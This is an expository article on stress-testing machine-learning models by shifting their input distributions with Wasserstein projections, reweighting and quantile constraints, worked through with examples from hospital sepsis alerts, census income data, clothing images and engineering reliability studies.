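# Testing a machine-learning model's robustness by perturbing its input distribution with Wasserstein projections and quantile shifts

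## What the test asks, and the ideas it needs

Perturbing a model's input distribution tests how far its behaviour depends on the population that supplied its data. The tester specifies a change to that population (such as an average age five years higher or a median income 10% lower), finds the population closest to the original that has this change, and runs the unaltered model on it. Wasserstein distance measures closeness by how far data points have to move. The model can be a black box, because the tester only needs to feed it inputs and record the outputs.

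COVID-19 gave hospitals a reason to want such a test. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that scores patients for their risk of sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts at a fixed threshold. In the three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 9% of patients triggered an alert on an average day (953 of 10,159). In the three weeks after, 21% did (1,363 of 6,634). Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

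Wong and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy, so it is hard to say whether the extra alerts were right. A hospital in the middle of such a change often cannot evaluate it either, because the true outcomes (the labels) arrive late. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical models that had all met their validation criteria before deployment. Labels took 3 to 14 days to arrive for one of these, a sepsis model, and 2 to 8 weeks for another, a diagnostic model. The sepsis model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without, fell from 0.80 in validation to 0.75 after the first six months of use.

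Even a retuned model can behave differently from place to place. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of the Epic model at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it to its own patients. The score threshold for detecting 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 at one system and 37 at another.

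### The model, its inputs and what can change

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models*, treat a model as a function $f$ that turns an input $x$, usually a list of several numbers, into an output $f(x)$. It may be a neural network fitted to data or a computer code that solves physical equations. The input distribution $P$ describes which inputs occur and how often. For an engineering code, experts choose $P$ explicitly, from measurements and judgement. For a machine-learning model, $P$ is normally just the dataset, with a weight of $1/n$ on each of its $n$ rows. The perturbed distribution $Q$ is what the tester puts in its place. (Readers who go to the literature should watch the letters, because some authors swap them.)

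The quantity of interest is the number whose stability the tester wants to know. It might be a mean output, an output quantile or the probability that a river overtops a dyke. Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, mostly use the share of positive predictions, which in the sepsis case is the alert rate. They cannot use accuracy, because a row that the tester has changed has no true label. For example, if the tester changes a patient's recorded age from 60 to 65, the new row doesn't describe a real patient, so it has no diagnosis to compare with the prediction.

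The test concerns covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Brightness and contrast change, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. In label shift, the classes become more or less common while each class looks the same as before. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. Under pure covariate shift, the best possible classifier stays the same, as *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) points out, but a model fitted to the old inputs may still be biased because its training data no longer reflect the inputs it receives.

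Real cases are rarely pure covariate shift or pure concept drift. The sepsis episode looks partly like covariate shift, because the mix of patients was sicker. But *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* lists the pandemic as an example of concept drift, and a new viral disease plausibly did change what a given set of vital signs meant. A test that perturbs inputs covers only covariate shift, and how much it misses varies. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* found that models generally predicted worse at hospitals other than their own, and that correcting for covariate shift recovered little of the loss. Kopanitsa found that missing and late inputs tracked the decline of the four clinical models much more closely than changes in patient demographics did. Missing values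 are also a change in the inputs, in a sense, but raising a mean or moving a quantile does not represent them.

Running the model can show whether a shift is harmful, which measuring the shift alone cannot. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that a large covariate shift can be harmless or harmful depending on where it falls relative to the model's decision boundary. The small numerical example below shows this.

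### Distribution functions, quantile functions and atoms

For example, five patients might have heart rates of 78, 94, 62, 86 and 70 beats per minute. The distribution $P$ gives each of these values a weight of one fifth.

Its cumulative distribution function, $F_P(t)$, is the share of patients whose rate is at most $t$. Three of the five patients have a rate of 78 or less, so $F_P(78)=0.6$. $F_P(80)$ is also 0.6, because the other two have rates above 80.

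The quantile function goes the other way, from a share to a value:

$$F_P^{\leftarrow}(a)=\inf\{t : F_P(t)\ge a\}.$$

The quantile function returns the smallest value at which the cumulative share reaches $a$. At $a=0.5$ it returns 78, the median. At $a=0.6$ it also returns 78, though any number between 78 and 86 is equally a 0.6-quantile; taking the smallest is a convention. According to Il Idrissi and colleagues, describing changes with quantiles has two advantages. Every distribution on the real line has quantiles, whereas a mean or variance may not exist, and the whole quantile function determines the distribution.

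An atom is a single value that has positive probability. Each of the five heart rates is an atom with mass 0.2, and the values in any other dataset are atoms too. A normal distribution has none. Many inputs combine atoms with a continuous part. For example, if 40% of patients have paid nothing towards their care and the rest have paid varying amounts, the distribution of payments has an atom of mass 0.4 at zero. The cumulative distribution function jumps by 0.4 there, and the quantile function is flat from level 0 to level 0.4.

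### Moving one distribution onto another

Now suppose a second group of five patients has rates of 92, 62, 102, 70 and 83. Call their distribution $Q$. A transport map is a rule that sends each point of $P$ to a new position so that the moved points have distribution $Q$. With one input there is a natural choice:

$$T(x)=F_Q^{\leftarrow}(F_P(x)).$$

$T$ maps $x$ to the value in the new distribution $Q$ that has the same rank as $x$ has in the old distribution $P$. The patient at 86 has $F_P(86)=0.8$, and the value at level 0.8 in $Q$ is 92, so $T(86)=92$.

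The Wasserstein distance measures how much movement the change takes. Its general definition, as Monteiro and Loubes state it for inputs of any dimension, is

$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\int \|x-y\|^2\,d\pi(x,y).$$

$\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of couplings, meaning joint distributions whose first component has distribution $P$ and whose second has distribution $Q$. A coupling can be read as a plan for moving mass, which lists how much goes from each $x$ to each $y$. For each plan, the formula multiplies the mass moved by the square of the distance it travels and adds up the results. The distance $W_2$ is the square root of the smallest total that any plan achieves.

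Couplings are more general than maps because they can split the mass at a single point. If all of $P$ sits at 0, and $Q$ has half its mass at −1 and half at 1, no map can turn $P$ into $Q$, because a map must send 0 to one place. A coupling can send half the mass to each point, which gives $W_2=1$.

With one input, nobody has to search for the cheapest plan. The distance has the closed form

$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\int_0^1\bigl(F_P^{\leftarrow}(a)-F_Q^{\leftarrow}(a)\bigr)^2\,da,$$

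the squared gap between the two quantile functions, averaged over all levels. For two samples of equal size this comes down to sorting both and pairing smallest with smallest, next with next, and so on.

| Rank | Rate in P | Rate in Q | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 78 | 83 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 86 | 92 | 6 | 36 |
| 5 | 94 | 102 | 8 | 64 |

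The squares add up to 125, their mean is 25, and $W_2$ is 5 beats per minute. Pairing the patients in the order in which the two lists first appeared gives a mean squared difference of 649 instead. Sorting both lists minimizes the mean because it leaves no crossed pairs. If $a<b$ and $c<d$, the crossed pairing of $a$ with $d$ and $b$ with $c$ has a sum of squared differences exactly $2(b-a)(d-c)$ larger than the pairing of $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$, so undoing a crossing always reduces the mean.

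The same five points show that distance alone doesn't determine whether a shift matters. Suppose a simple model raises an alert at 90 beats or more. Going from $P$ to $Q$ doubles its alert rate from 20% to 40%. If the threshold were 75 instead, the alert rate would be 60% under both distributions, even though the Wasserstein distance between them is still 5.

Most models have many inputs, and the inputs depend on one another. The copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes this dependence through ranks alone. It is the joint distribution of the variables $U_i=F_{P_i}(X_i)$, where $P_i$ is the distribution of input $i$ on its own and $U_i$ is the input's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. (The definition needs extra care for data with atoms.) Suppose the five patients, in order of heart rate, take 12, 16, 14, 22 and 20 breaths a minute. Their rank pairs are (1,1), (2,3), (3,2), (4,5)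 and (5,4). If the tester changes the heart rates with the map $T$ above and leaves the breathing rates alone, the ranks don't change, so the copula doesn't either. The rank correlation stays at 0.8, but the ordinary correlation, which also depends on the values, falls from 0.84 to 0.82.

### Three questions

A tester can use this method to answer three questions about a model, and the crude alert at 90 beats is enough to show how they differ.

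One can ask what happens under a stated change. Many distributions will fit any such statement, so the tester takes the one closest to $P$, which is the Wasserstein projection:

$$Q=\arg\min_{G\in\mathcal{C}} W_2(P,G),$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of distributions that meet the constraint. If the constraint is that mean heart rate rises by 6 beats, the closest distribution adds 6 to every patient. The rates become 68, 76, 84, 92 and 100, and the alert rate goes from 20% to 40%. This is the question for somebody who has a forecast or a scenario and must decide whether to go on relying on the model if it comes true. Il Idrissi and colleagues give the example of a country with a median wage of 2,000 dollars, where analysts expect a fall of 200. Economists have no data yet on the new wages, but they can see how their macroeconomic model behaves on the closest distribution with a median of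 1,800.

The worst-case question is which distribution does the most damage among all those within a given distance of $P$ (a Wasserstein ball). It limits the size of the change but doesn't specify a scenario. The uniform shift above has a Wasserstein distance of 6. Somebody trying to cause alerts within that distance would raise the two patients at 86 and 78 to exactly 90 and leave the other three unchanged. This change has a distance of $\sqrt{(4^2+12^2)/5}\approx 5.7$, and 60% of patients now trigger an alert. The answer is useful to someone who has to vouch for a model without knowing which change is coming, for instance when approving it for a safety-critical use. It is pessimistic by design and depends entirely on a radius that somebody has to choose beforehand.

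The last question is how small a shift can cause a given level of harm. Suppose a ward cannot cope once 40% of its patients trigger alerts. Moving one patient from 86 to 90 is enough to reach that level, at a distance of $\sqrt{16/5}\approx 1.8$. A uniform rise reaches it only at 4 beats. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) evaluate a model by the smallest perturbation of the data that raises its expected loss to a set threshold. Their measure of perturbation also accounts for reweighting data points, so it is broader than $W_2$. They used it to compare models and features on income, health-insurance and COVID-19 mortality predictions. The criterion is best suited to decisions based on such comparisons, such as which of two models to buy or which input to watch most closely.

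*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers this last approach more intuitive than the worst-case one, because nobody has to fix the size of the shift in advance. That seems right, since most people can name an error rate they would not accept, but few can name a Wasserstein radius. The result is still a distance, though, and somebody has to judge whether 1.8 beats is a lot. When harm means prediction error, the calculation also needs labels. Blanchet and colleagues provide them by proposing a cost function that lets inputs move while every row keeps its original label, an assumption that is fair for small movements but may not be for large ones.

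Papers do not always separate the questions. In their introduction, Monteiro and Loubes describe finding the worst distribution within a radius, but they derive the projection onto a stated change and use it in their main experiments.

### Where the method comes from

The test draws on three lines of work. The oldest comes from engineers who simulate floods, structures or reactors and are unsure of their input distributions. The 2022 preprint has five authors, three of whom work at the research laboratory of EDF, the French electricity company. One of its two test cases is the water level of a river near an industrial site. The model represents the roughness of the riverbed as a coefficient between 20 and 50, but those bounds are uncertain, so the preprint examines how the model behaves if the range is really 5 to 65. Engineers in this field had already built indices that measure how a failure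 probability responds when one input's distribution changes.

The stress test comes from finance, where regulators ask how a bank would fare under a specified shock. Value-at-risk, the standard risk measure, is a quantile of a portfolio's losses, and the European Banking Authority has required scenarios built from shifted value-at-risk percentiles. In 2013, Breuer and Csiszár searched for the plausible distribution that maximises a portfolio's loss, using relative entropy to measure plausibility.

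The third line of work is on explaining machine-learning models. Bachoc and colleagues proposed explaining a model by changing the mean of one input and observing how the predictions change. They used an entropic projection, which reweights the existing data points without moving them. Il Idrissi and colleagues replaced entropy with Wasserstein distance and means with quantiles, partly so that one method would work for both engineers, whose distributions are often continuous, and data scientists, whose distributions consist of atoms.

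### The steps of a test

When the question is about a stated change, a test runs as follows.

1. Choose the input to perturb and the quantity of interest. An input that matters to the model and that people have reason to expect will change is the obvious candidate. The quantity has to be one that the tester can compute without labels.
2. State the change as a constraint on the distribution: a new mean, a new value for some quantile, a wider range. Testers usually set up a series of such constraints, from a large decrease through no change to a large increase, so that they get a curve and not a single number. Anything that should stay put, such as the median or the lower tail, goes in as a further constraint.
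3. Compute the closest distribution that meets the constraint, and the transport map that leads to it. Apply the map to every row of the data.
4. Run the model on the moved rows. The model must be the one already trained; refitting it to the perturbed data would answer a different question.
5. Compare the quantity of interest with its value on the original data. It also helps to look at individual rows, since predictions can flip in both directions and leave the overall share almost unchanged.
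6. Check the errors. The moved data should actually satisfy the constraint, which a numerical solver may meet only approximately. The difference found in step 5 should be larger than the noise one would expect from a sample of that size. And somebody who knows the field should look through the moved rows for impossible ones, such as a negative payment or a patient with 2.4 previous admissions.

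## Changing an average by moving data points or reweighting them

The simplest change a tester can ask for is a new mean for one input. For example, if the tester raises the mean heart rate by 6 beats, the closest distribution is the one in which every patient's heart rate is 6 beats higher. For any input distribution with a finite variance, adding the same constant to every value gives the closest distribution with the new mean.

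### Moving every point by the same amount

Suppose the input has mean $m$ under $P$ and the tester wants a mean of $t$. Pick any distribution with mean $t$ and any plan for moving $P$ onto it, and let $D$ be the signed distance that a randomly chosen piece of probability mass travels under the plan. The average of $D$ has to be $t-m$, because that is how far the mean moves. The cost of the plan is the average of $D^2$, which splits into two parts:

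$$\mathbb{E}[D^2]=(t-m)^2+\operatorname{Var}(D).$$

To move an input variable's mean from $m$ to $t$, the Wasserstein projection adds $t-m$ to that variable at every data point. The mean squared distance moved is the square of the average shift, which the target fixes at $(t-m)^2$, plus the variance of the shifts, which is zero when every point shifts by the same amount. $W_2$ therefore equals $|t-m|$, the size of the change in the mean. Any other input variables stay unchanged, since moving them would increase the distance without helping to meet the constraint.

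The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean of 3. To raise the mean to 3.5, the projection adds 0.5 to each value, which gives a distance of 0.5 from the original distribution. Moving only the largest value, from 5 to 7.5, would produce the same mean at a distance of about 1.12.

### Constraints on other averages

Monteiro and Loubes prove a general result for constraints on averages. The tester chooses a continuous function $\Phi$ of the inputs and states what its average should be. For the mean of the first input, $\Phi(x)=x_1$. Adding $x_1^2$ as a second function controls the spread as well, and the product $x_1x_2$ controls how two inputs vary together. The projection then sends each data point $y$ to

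$$T_\lambda(y)\in\arg\min_x\left\{\|x-y\|^2-\lambda^\top\Phi(x)\right\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ (one number for each constraint) sets how much squared distance it is worth spending on an extra unit of $\Phi$. At $\lambda=0$ nothing moves. The tester adjusts $\lambda$ until the moved points have the required average:

$$t=\int\Phi(T_\lambda(y))\,dP(y).$$

No other distribution that meets the constraint is closer to the original. For any plan that meets the constraint and takes a starting point $X$ to an end point $Y$, the average squared distance minus $\lambda^\top t$ equals the average of $\|Y-X\|^2-\lambda^\top\Phi(Y)$, and $T_\lambda$ minimizes that expression at each starting point. The theorem's converse, that every projection has this form, is harder to prove.

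For the mean of one input, setting the derivative to zero gives $x_1=y_1+\lambda/2$, which is the constant shift again, with $\lambda=1$ in the example. Constraining both the mean and the mean square gives a shift and a stretch, $x_1=(y_1+\lambda_1/2)/(1-\lambda_2)$. To double the variance of the five values from 2 to 4 while keeping their mean at 3, the map multiplies each value's distance from 3 by $\sqrt2$, which gives 0.17, 1.59, 3, 4.41 and 5.83. With a constraint on the product of two inputs, each input moves by $\lambda/2$ times the other's new value. This map exists only when $\lambda$ lies between −2 and 2, because outside that range the expression has no minimum. With two inputs, the units also matter, because a squared distance that adds dollars to years depends on whether the dollars are in thousands.

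If the tester asks for an average of at least $t$, the same map applies with a nonnegative multiplier, and nothing moves if the data already meet the condition. When the minimum has no closed-form solution, gradient descent can find it separately for each point. Monteiro and Loubes also consider using the model's score as $\Phi$, which finds the smallest movement of the inputs that brings the mean score to a chosen value. This requires the model's gradients, so the model can no longer be treated as a black box. A quantile constraint also fixes the average of a function, one that equals 1 up to some value and 0 beyond it, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires a continuous function.

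The problem has a dual, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over the multiplier:

$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\max_\lambda\left\{\lambda^\top t+\int\min_x\left(\|x-y\|^2-\lambda^\top\Phi(x)\right)dP(y)\right\}.$$

For the five values, the expression in the outer braces equals $0.5\lambda-\lambda^2/4$. Its maximum, at $\lambda=1$, is 0.25, the square of the distance found above. Any other $\lambda$ gives a smaller value (0.24 at $\lambda=0.8$), so every $\lambda$ gives a lower bound on the true squared distance. The dual is therefore useful for checking a numerical solution. If the moved data meet the constraint and their squared distance from the original data equals the bound, they are the projection.

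### Reweighting the rows

The entropic projection makes the same change in the mean by reweighting the rows. Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a dataset of $n$ rows with new weights $w_i$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\log(n\,w_i).$$

It is zero when all the weights are still $1/n$, and infinite if $Q$ puts any probability on a value that is absent from the data. Among all weightings with mean $t$, the one with the smallest divergence is

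$$w_i=\frac{e^{\xi x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\xi x_j}},$$

where the single number $\xi$ is whatever makes the weighted mean equal $t$. A computer finds it quickly by minimising a convex function. For the five values and a mean of 3.5, $\xi$ is about 0.257, so each weight is 1.29 times the one before.

| Original value | Original weight | Value after moving | Weight after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.112 |
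| 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.187 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.242 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.313 |

Both perturbed distributions have a mean of 3.5, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about a model. Suppose a classifier flags values above 5.2. It flags none of the original data. Moving the points raises the rate to 20%, but reweighting leaves it at 0% because no row has a value that high. If the threshold is 4.8 instead, the classifier flags 20% of the original data. Moving the points leaves the rate at 20%, since 5.5 is the only moved value above the threshold, but reweighting raises it to 31%.

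Each projection is closest to the original distribution only under the distance it minimizes. The reweighted distribution has a Wasserstein distance of 0.71 from the original, compared with 0.5 for the moved one. The moved distribution has an infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original because none of its values occur in the original.

Reweighting can only reach means strictly between the smallest and largest values in the data. Bachoc and colleagues did not find this restrictive in their examples, but the weight concentrates on a few rows well before the mean reaches either limit. At a mean of 4.5, the single row at 5 carries 66% of the weight, so the test mostly reflects the model's behavior on that row. Moving the data points has no such limit. For the same mean, it gives values from 2.5 to 6.5, though 6.5 may not make sense for the variable.

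The two methods also affect the other inputs differently. Suppose the tester raises the mean heart rate of the five patients in the earlier example by 4 beats per minute. Moving the data points leaves the breathing rates unchanged, so their mean stays at 16.8. Reweighting gives more weight to patients with fast hearts, who also tend to breathe fast, so the mean breathing rate rises to 17.9. Reweighting is closer to what would happen if a real change brought in sicker patients, while moving the points gives exactly the right result if a new monitor reads 4 beats too high.

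Reweighting also keeps each row's true label, so Bachoc and colleagues can plot the model's error rate against the new mean. They couldn't do this with moved data points, which describe people who don't exist and so have no true labels. Their printed formula for the false positive rate divides by the share of positive predictions, so anyone who implements it will get the share of positive predictions that are wrong instead. The reweighted error rate is only as trustworthy as the assumption that rows with a given set of inputs and outputs would stay representative after the shift.

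Bachoc and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset, census records that researchers use to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on 25,600 records and tested them on 6,400. Years of education strongly affected the share of people the models predicted to be high earners. Raising the mean age also increased that share at first, but further rises made no difference. The errors were most sensitive to working hours. All three models did worse when more people worked long hours, perhaps because many of those people still earn little.

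### Earlier indices for engineering models

Reweighting came to machine learning from the indices engineers use for failure probabilities. In *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012) replaced one input's density $f$ with the closest density, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, that had a different mean or variance. Shifting the mean this way multiplies $f(x)$ by an exponential in $x$, the continuous form of the weights above.

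Their index compares the failure probability $p$ with its perturbed value $p_\delta$:

$$S_\delta=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p_\delta}{p}-1 & \text{if } p_\delta\ge p,\\[2mm] 1-\dfrac{p}{p_\delta} & \text{if } p_\delta<p.\end{cases}$$

If a shift raises the probability from 2% to 6%, the index is 2. If it cuts the probability from 6% to 2%, the index is −2, so rises and falls by the same factor get scores of the same size. When the index is positive, an error in the assumed distribution could lead the engineer to underestimate the risk. Lemaître and colleagues estimate $p_\delta$ from existing simulations by weighting each failure by the ratio of the new density to the old one at that input.

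The index assumes that the inputs are independent and have densities. When the input is normal, the exponential factor turns it into another normal distribution with the same variance and a new mean. Moving every point by the same amount gives the same result, so the two projections agree. They differ for other distributions. For example, if reweighting raises the mean of a uniform input between fixed bounds, probability concentrates near the upper bound, whereas moving the points shifts the whole interval up, past that bound.

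Sueur, Iooss and Delage (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis using perturbed-law based indices for quantiles*, adapted the index to a quantile of the output by replacing the two probabilities with the original and perturbed quantiles. They applied it to a component in a power plant's hydraulic system that could overheat during an incident. Experts could give only upper and lower bounds for nine physical constants, so the analysts assumed uniform distributions and then tested that choice. They used 1,000 runs of the simulation and 100 shifts of each mean, ranging from one standard deviation down to one standard deviation up. Lowering the mean of the most influential input raised the 95% quantile of peak temperature by at most 4%. In theory the mean of a uniform input can move by $\sqrt3$ standard deviations before it reaches a bound, but the analysts kept to smaller shifts because they ran into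 numerical problems near that limit.

A different objection concerns the choice of a mean in the first place. Gauchy, Stenger and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Geometry Approach to Robustness Analysis for the Uncertainty Quantification*, call it essentially arbitrary, and they point out that the same perturbation can be a small change for one input distribution and a large one for another. They replace it with the Fisher distance (also Fisher-Rao), which measures how easily a sample of data would distinguish two distributions in the same parametric family. They then examine all the distributions at a chosen distance $\delta$ from the original and report the largest and smallest value of a simpler index,

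$$S=\frac{q_\delta-q}{q},$$

where $q$ is the output quantile and $q_\delta$ its perturbed value.

The Fisher and Wasserstein distances can give very different sizes for the same shift. If the mean of a normal distribution rises by 1, the Wasserstein distance is 1 whether the standard deviation is 1 or 5. The Fisher distance is about 0.98 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, because a shift of 1 is hard to notice in widely scattered data. Fisher distance suits an engineer who fitted the distribution to a few measurements and wants to know how wrong the fit could be. Wasserstein distance is more suitable when prices have risen or a sensor has drifted, because it measures how far the values moved.

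Gauchy and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent, that each has a distribution from a parametric family, and that the bounds are fixed and certain. They applied the method to a simulated loss of coolant in a scaled-down nuclear reactor, with seven uncertain inputs and 1,000 existing runs. They sampled 100 densities at each distance and found that two inputs had the most influence on the peak temperature of the fuel rods' cladding. An earlier method, which perturbed one parameter at a time, had not identified the same pair. Their results on a textbook function with three normal inputs perhaps show more clearly the risk of testing only changes in the mean. The perturbation of the third input that most raised the output's 95% quantile increased that input's variance and left its mean almost unchanged.

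### Mean shifts on incomes, clothes and houses

Monteiro and Loubes tested the moving version on three datasets. To compare inputs with different units, they use the same scale of perturbation intensity as Bachoc and colleagues. For an intensity $\tau$ between −1 and 1, the new mean is

$$t=\begin{cases}m+\tau\,(m-q_{0.05}) & \text{if }\tau\le 0,\\ m+\tau\,(q_{0.95}-m) & \text{if }\tau\ge 0,\end{cases}$$

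where $q_{0.05}$ and $q_{0.95}$ are the input's 5% and 95% quantiles. At intensity 0 nothing changes, and at intensity 1 the mean moves all the way up to the old 95% quantile. That is a very large shift. With a mean age of 39 and a 95% quantile of 63, for example, it makes everybody 24 years older.

The first dataset was Adult again, this time with all 48,842 records. Monteiro and Loubes evaluated the classifiers at 21 intensities for each input. Perturbing age or education changed the predicted label of nearly 10% of people, whichever direction the mean moved. Raising education and weekly hours together increased the share of predicted high earners in a gradient-boosting model (another combination of decision trees). For naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the inputs as independent within each class, capital gains mattered most. These results don't prove that the models are faulty, because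 a model that predicts income should respond when everybody has several more years of schooling, and the experiment has no standard for how many labels should change.

The second experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. Monteiro and Loubes trained a neural network to 91% accuracy and then changed the average brightness. The projection for this constraint adds the same amount to every pixel, and they clipped any values outside the valid range. Brightening changed almost 20% of the predicted labels, while darkening had little effect. As the pictures grew brighter, the network predicted sandals and sneakers less often and ankle boots more often.

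The difference between brightening and darkening may come partly from the cut-off. The pictures have black backgrounds, and a black pixel cannot get darker, so darkening alters only the garment, while brightening also turns the background grey. Monteiro and Loubes also write that brighter pictures improve the classification of bags because the handle becomes clearer. Their measure seems to count how often the network assigns each class, and that count would also rise if the network mistook other things for bags. Measuring accuracy would have shown which was happening. The true labels remain usable in this experiment, unlike in the one on incomes, because a brightened picture of a bag is still a picture of a bag.

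The third dataset, Boston Housing, has 506 rows, of which Monteiro and Loubes kept 20% for testing. They studied the mean and variance of the predicted price. More rooms raised the mean. The percentage of residents whom the dataset classes as "lower status" also had a strong influence, but their description of it is hard to follow. They write that its influence is opposite to that of the number of rooms, and then that lower values of it decrease the price, which would be the same influence. Distance from employment centres had little effect on the mean, but predicted prices varied more when the houses were closer to those centres.

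Monteiro and Loubes then compared the moving test with other tools, using an XGBoost model and 9,769 test records from Adult. SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the inputs, ranked capital gains first for one individual and marital status first when averaged over the dataset. Counting how often the trees split on each input put age first. The Wasserstein and entropic projections both ranked education first. Monteiro and Loubes consider their answer more reasonable for a whole population, but I would not conclude much from the disagreement with SHAP. Marital status is a category, so adding half a unit to it is meaningless, and a test that shifts averages can't rank it fairly.

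The comparison with the entropic projection is more informative, since both tests imposed the same means. Both showed more predicted high earners as working hours rose, with a stronger effect under reweighting. As the mean age rose, the share of predicted high earners also rose under reweighting, but under moving it peaked around middle age and then fell. Monteiro and Loubes call the peak more realistic. However, the two curves describe different populations. Reweighting gives more influence to people who are already old, with their actual jobs and hours, whereas moving can turn a 40-year-old with a full-time job into a 64-year-old with the same job. Neither curve has been checked against an older population, so which one is more realistic is a matter of opinion.

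### Problems with adding a constant

Bachoc and colleagues reject the practice of raising one variable step by step and running the model on the artificial rows. They argue that it ignores the correlations between inputs and that the new rows may be outliers. But the Wasserstein projection does exactly this when the constraint is a mean. Monteiro and Loubes (Loubes is an author of both papers) write that the projection keeps the new distribution from being an outlier, and they contrast it with naive interventions, but for a mean shift the two are the same. The theorem proves that the naive intervention changes the mean while moving the distribution as little as possible in Wasserstein distance, but this does not make the rows plausible.

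Moving data points can badly distort a variable like capital gains, which is zero for most people. Suppose 92 people out of 100 have no gains and the other eight have 12,500 dollars each, so that the mean is 1,000. Doubling the mean by moving points gives each of the 92 a gain of 1,000 dollars, and a decision tree that splits at 500 then groups all of them with the investors. Reweighting instead raises the share of people with gains from 8% to 16% and leaves 84% with nothing, which is far more like a real population. Lowering the mean by moving points produces negative gains. These distortions may partly explain the strong effect of capital gains in the naive Bayes model and the finding that raising them makes a classifier look fairer to women.

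Shifting integer inputs can produce a misleading response curve. If years of education are whole numbers and a tree splits at 12.5, adding 0.4 to everyone's value moves nobody across the split, while adding 0.6 moves everyone with 12 years across at once. The curve can therefore have flat stretches and sudden jumps that come from the spacing of the values and reveal little about the model's sensitivity. Rounding the shifted values makes them whole numbers again, but the mean then misses its target, sometimes by a lot.

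Inputs with fixed limits are easier to repair. If the valid values run from 0 to 5, the theorem still applies with the minimum taken over that range. The projection adds a constant to every value and sets any result outside the range to the nearest limit, so the constant has to be larger to make up for this clipping. To raise the mean of the five values to 3.5 under a ceiling of 5, the tester adds 0.625, which gives 1.625, 2.625, 3.625, 4.625 and 5. Adding only 0.5 and then clipping would leave the mean at 3.4. The same correction works for pixels.

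A logarithmic scale often works better for money. Adding 5,000 dollars to every income raises an income of 10,000 by 50% but an income of 100,000 by only 5%. If the tester measures distance between the logarithms of income and constrains their mean, the projection multiplies every income by the same factor, as inflation roughly does. Logarithms require positive values, so this won't work for the capital gains.

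Monteiro and Loubes chose models that are insensitive to the scale of the inputs because, they say, the analysis would break down for algorithms that need standardised inputs (with the mean subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation). This would happen if the tester recomputed the mean and standard deviation on the moved data, because subtracting the new mean cancels the shift exactly and the model receives the same numbers as before. The shift remains if the tester keeps the mean and standard deviation from the training data, as a deployed model would, so this limitation looks avoidable for an ordinary mean shift.

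### Choosing between the two

The argument for moving data points is that it can produce values the data don't contain. Monteiro and Loubes argue that moving creates new people and so allows a wider exploration than reweighting, which only reuses the observed ones. Il Idrissi and colleagues make the same point from an engineering perspective. With Kullback-Leibler divergence, a tester who starts from a dataset can never get a continuous distribution, because all the probability has to stay on the observed rows. They add that the divergence is hard to explain to people outside statistics. A distance in beats per minute or dollars is much easier to discuss with a doctor or a bank.

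These are good reasons to move the data points when the expected change would produce values not seen in the data or alter everyone's value in the same way, as a recalibrated instrument or a hotter climate might. They are weaker reasons when the mix of people in the population changes. An ageing town will have more 70-year-olds like the ones it already has, and reweighting describes them better, including their correlations and labels, as long as the data contain enough of them.

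Running both tests is often worthwhile. Once the model has run on the original rows, reweighting needs no further predictions, so it adds almost no computation to the moving test. When the two tests give different results, as they did for age, the tester can pick out the moved rows whose predictions changed and ask an expert in the field whether such people exist.

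## Shifting a quantile and computing the closest distribution

The Wasserstein projection shifts a mean by adding the same amount to every value, but it shifts a quantile by moving only a minority of the values, all to a single point. A quantile test therefore changes the data much less than a similar-sounding mean test.

### Reasons to constrain a quantile

Il Idrissi and colleagues prefer quantiles partly because they always exist, whereas a mean may not. This advantage matters less here because $W_2$ requires a finite variance, and any distribution with a finite variance also has a mean.

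A better reason is that people often state what they know or fear as quantiles. Bank regulators do so when they set value-at-risk scenarios, and studies of drought risk feed quantiles of soil wetness and climate variables into models that predict costs. A quantile is also the best single estimate when errors in the two directions have different costs. For example, suppose each hospital bed too few costs nine times as much as each bed too many. The number of beds with the lowest expected cost is then the 90% quantile of demand. (Il Idrissi and colleagues attach the two costs the wrong way round in their preprint, which would give the 10% quantile.)

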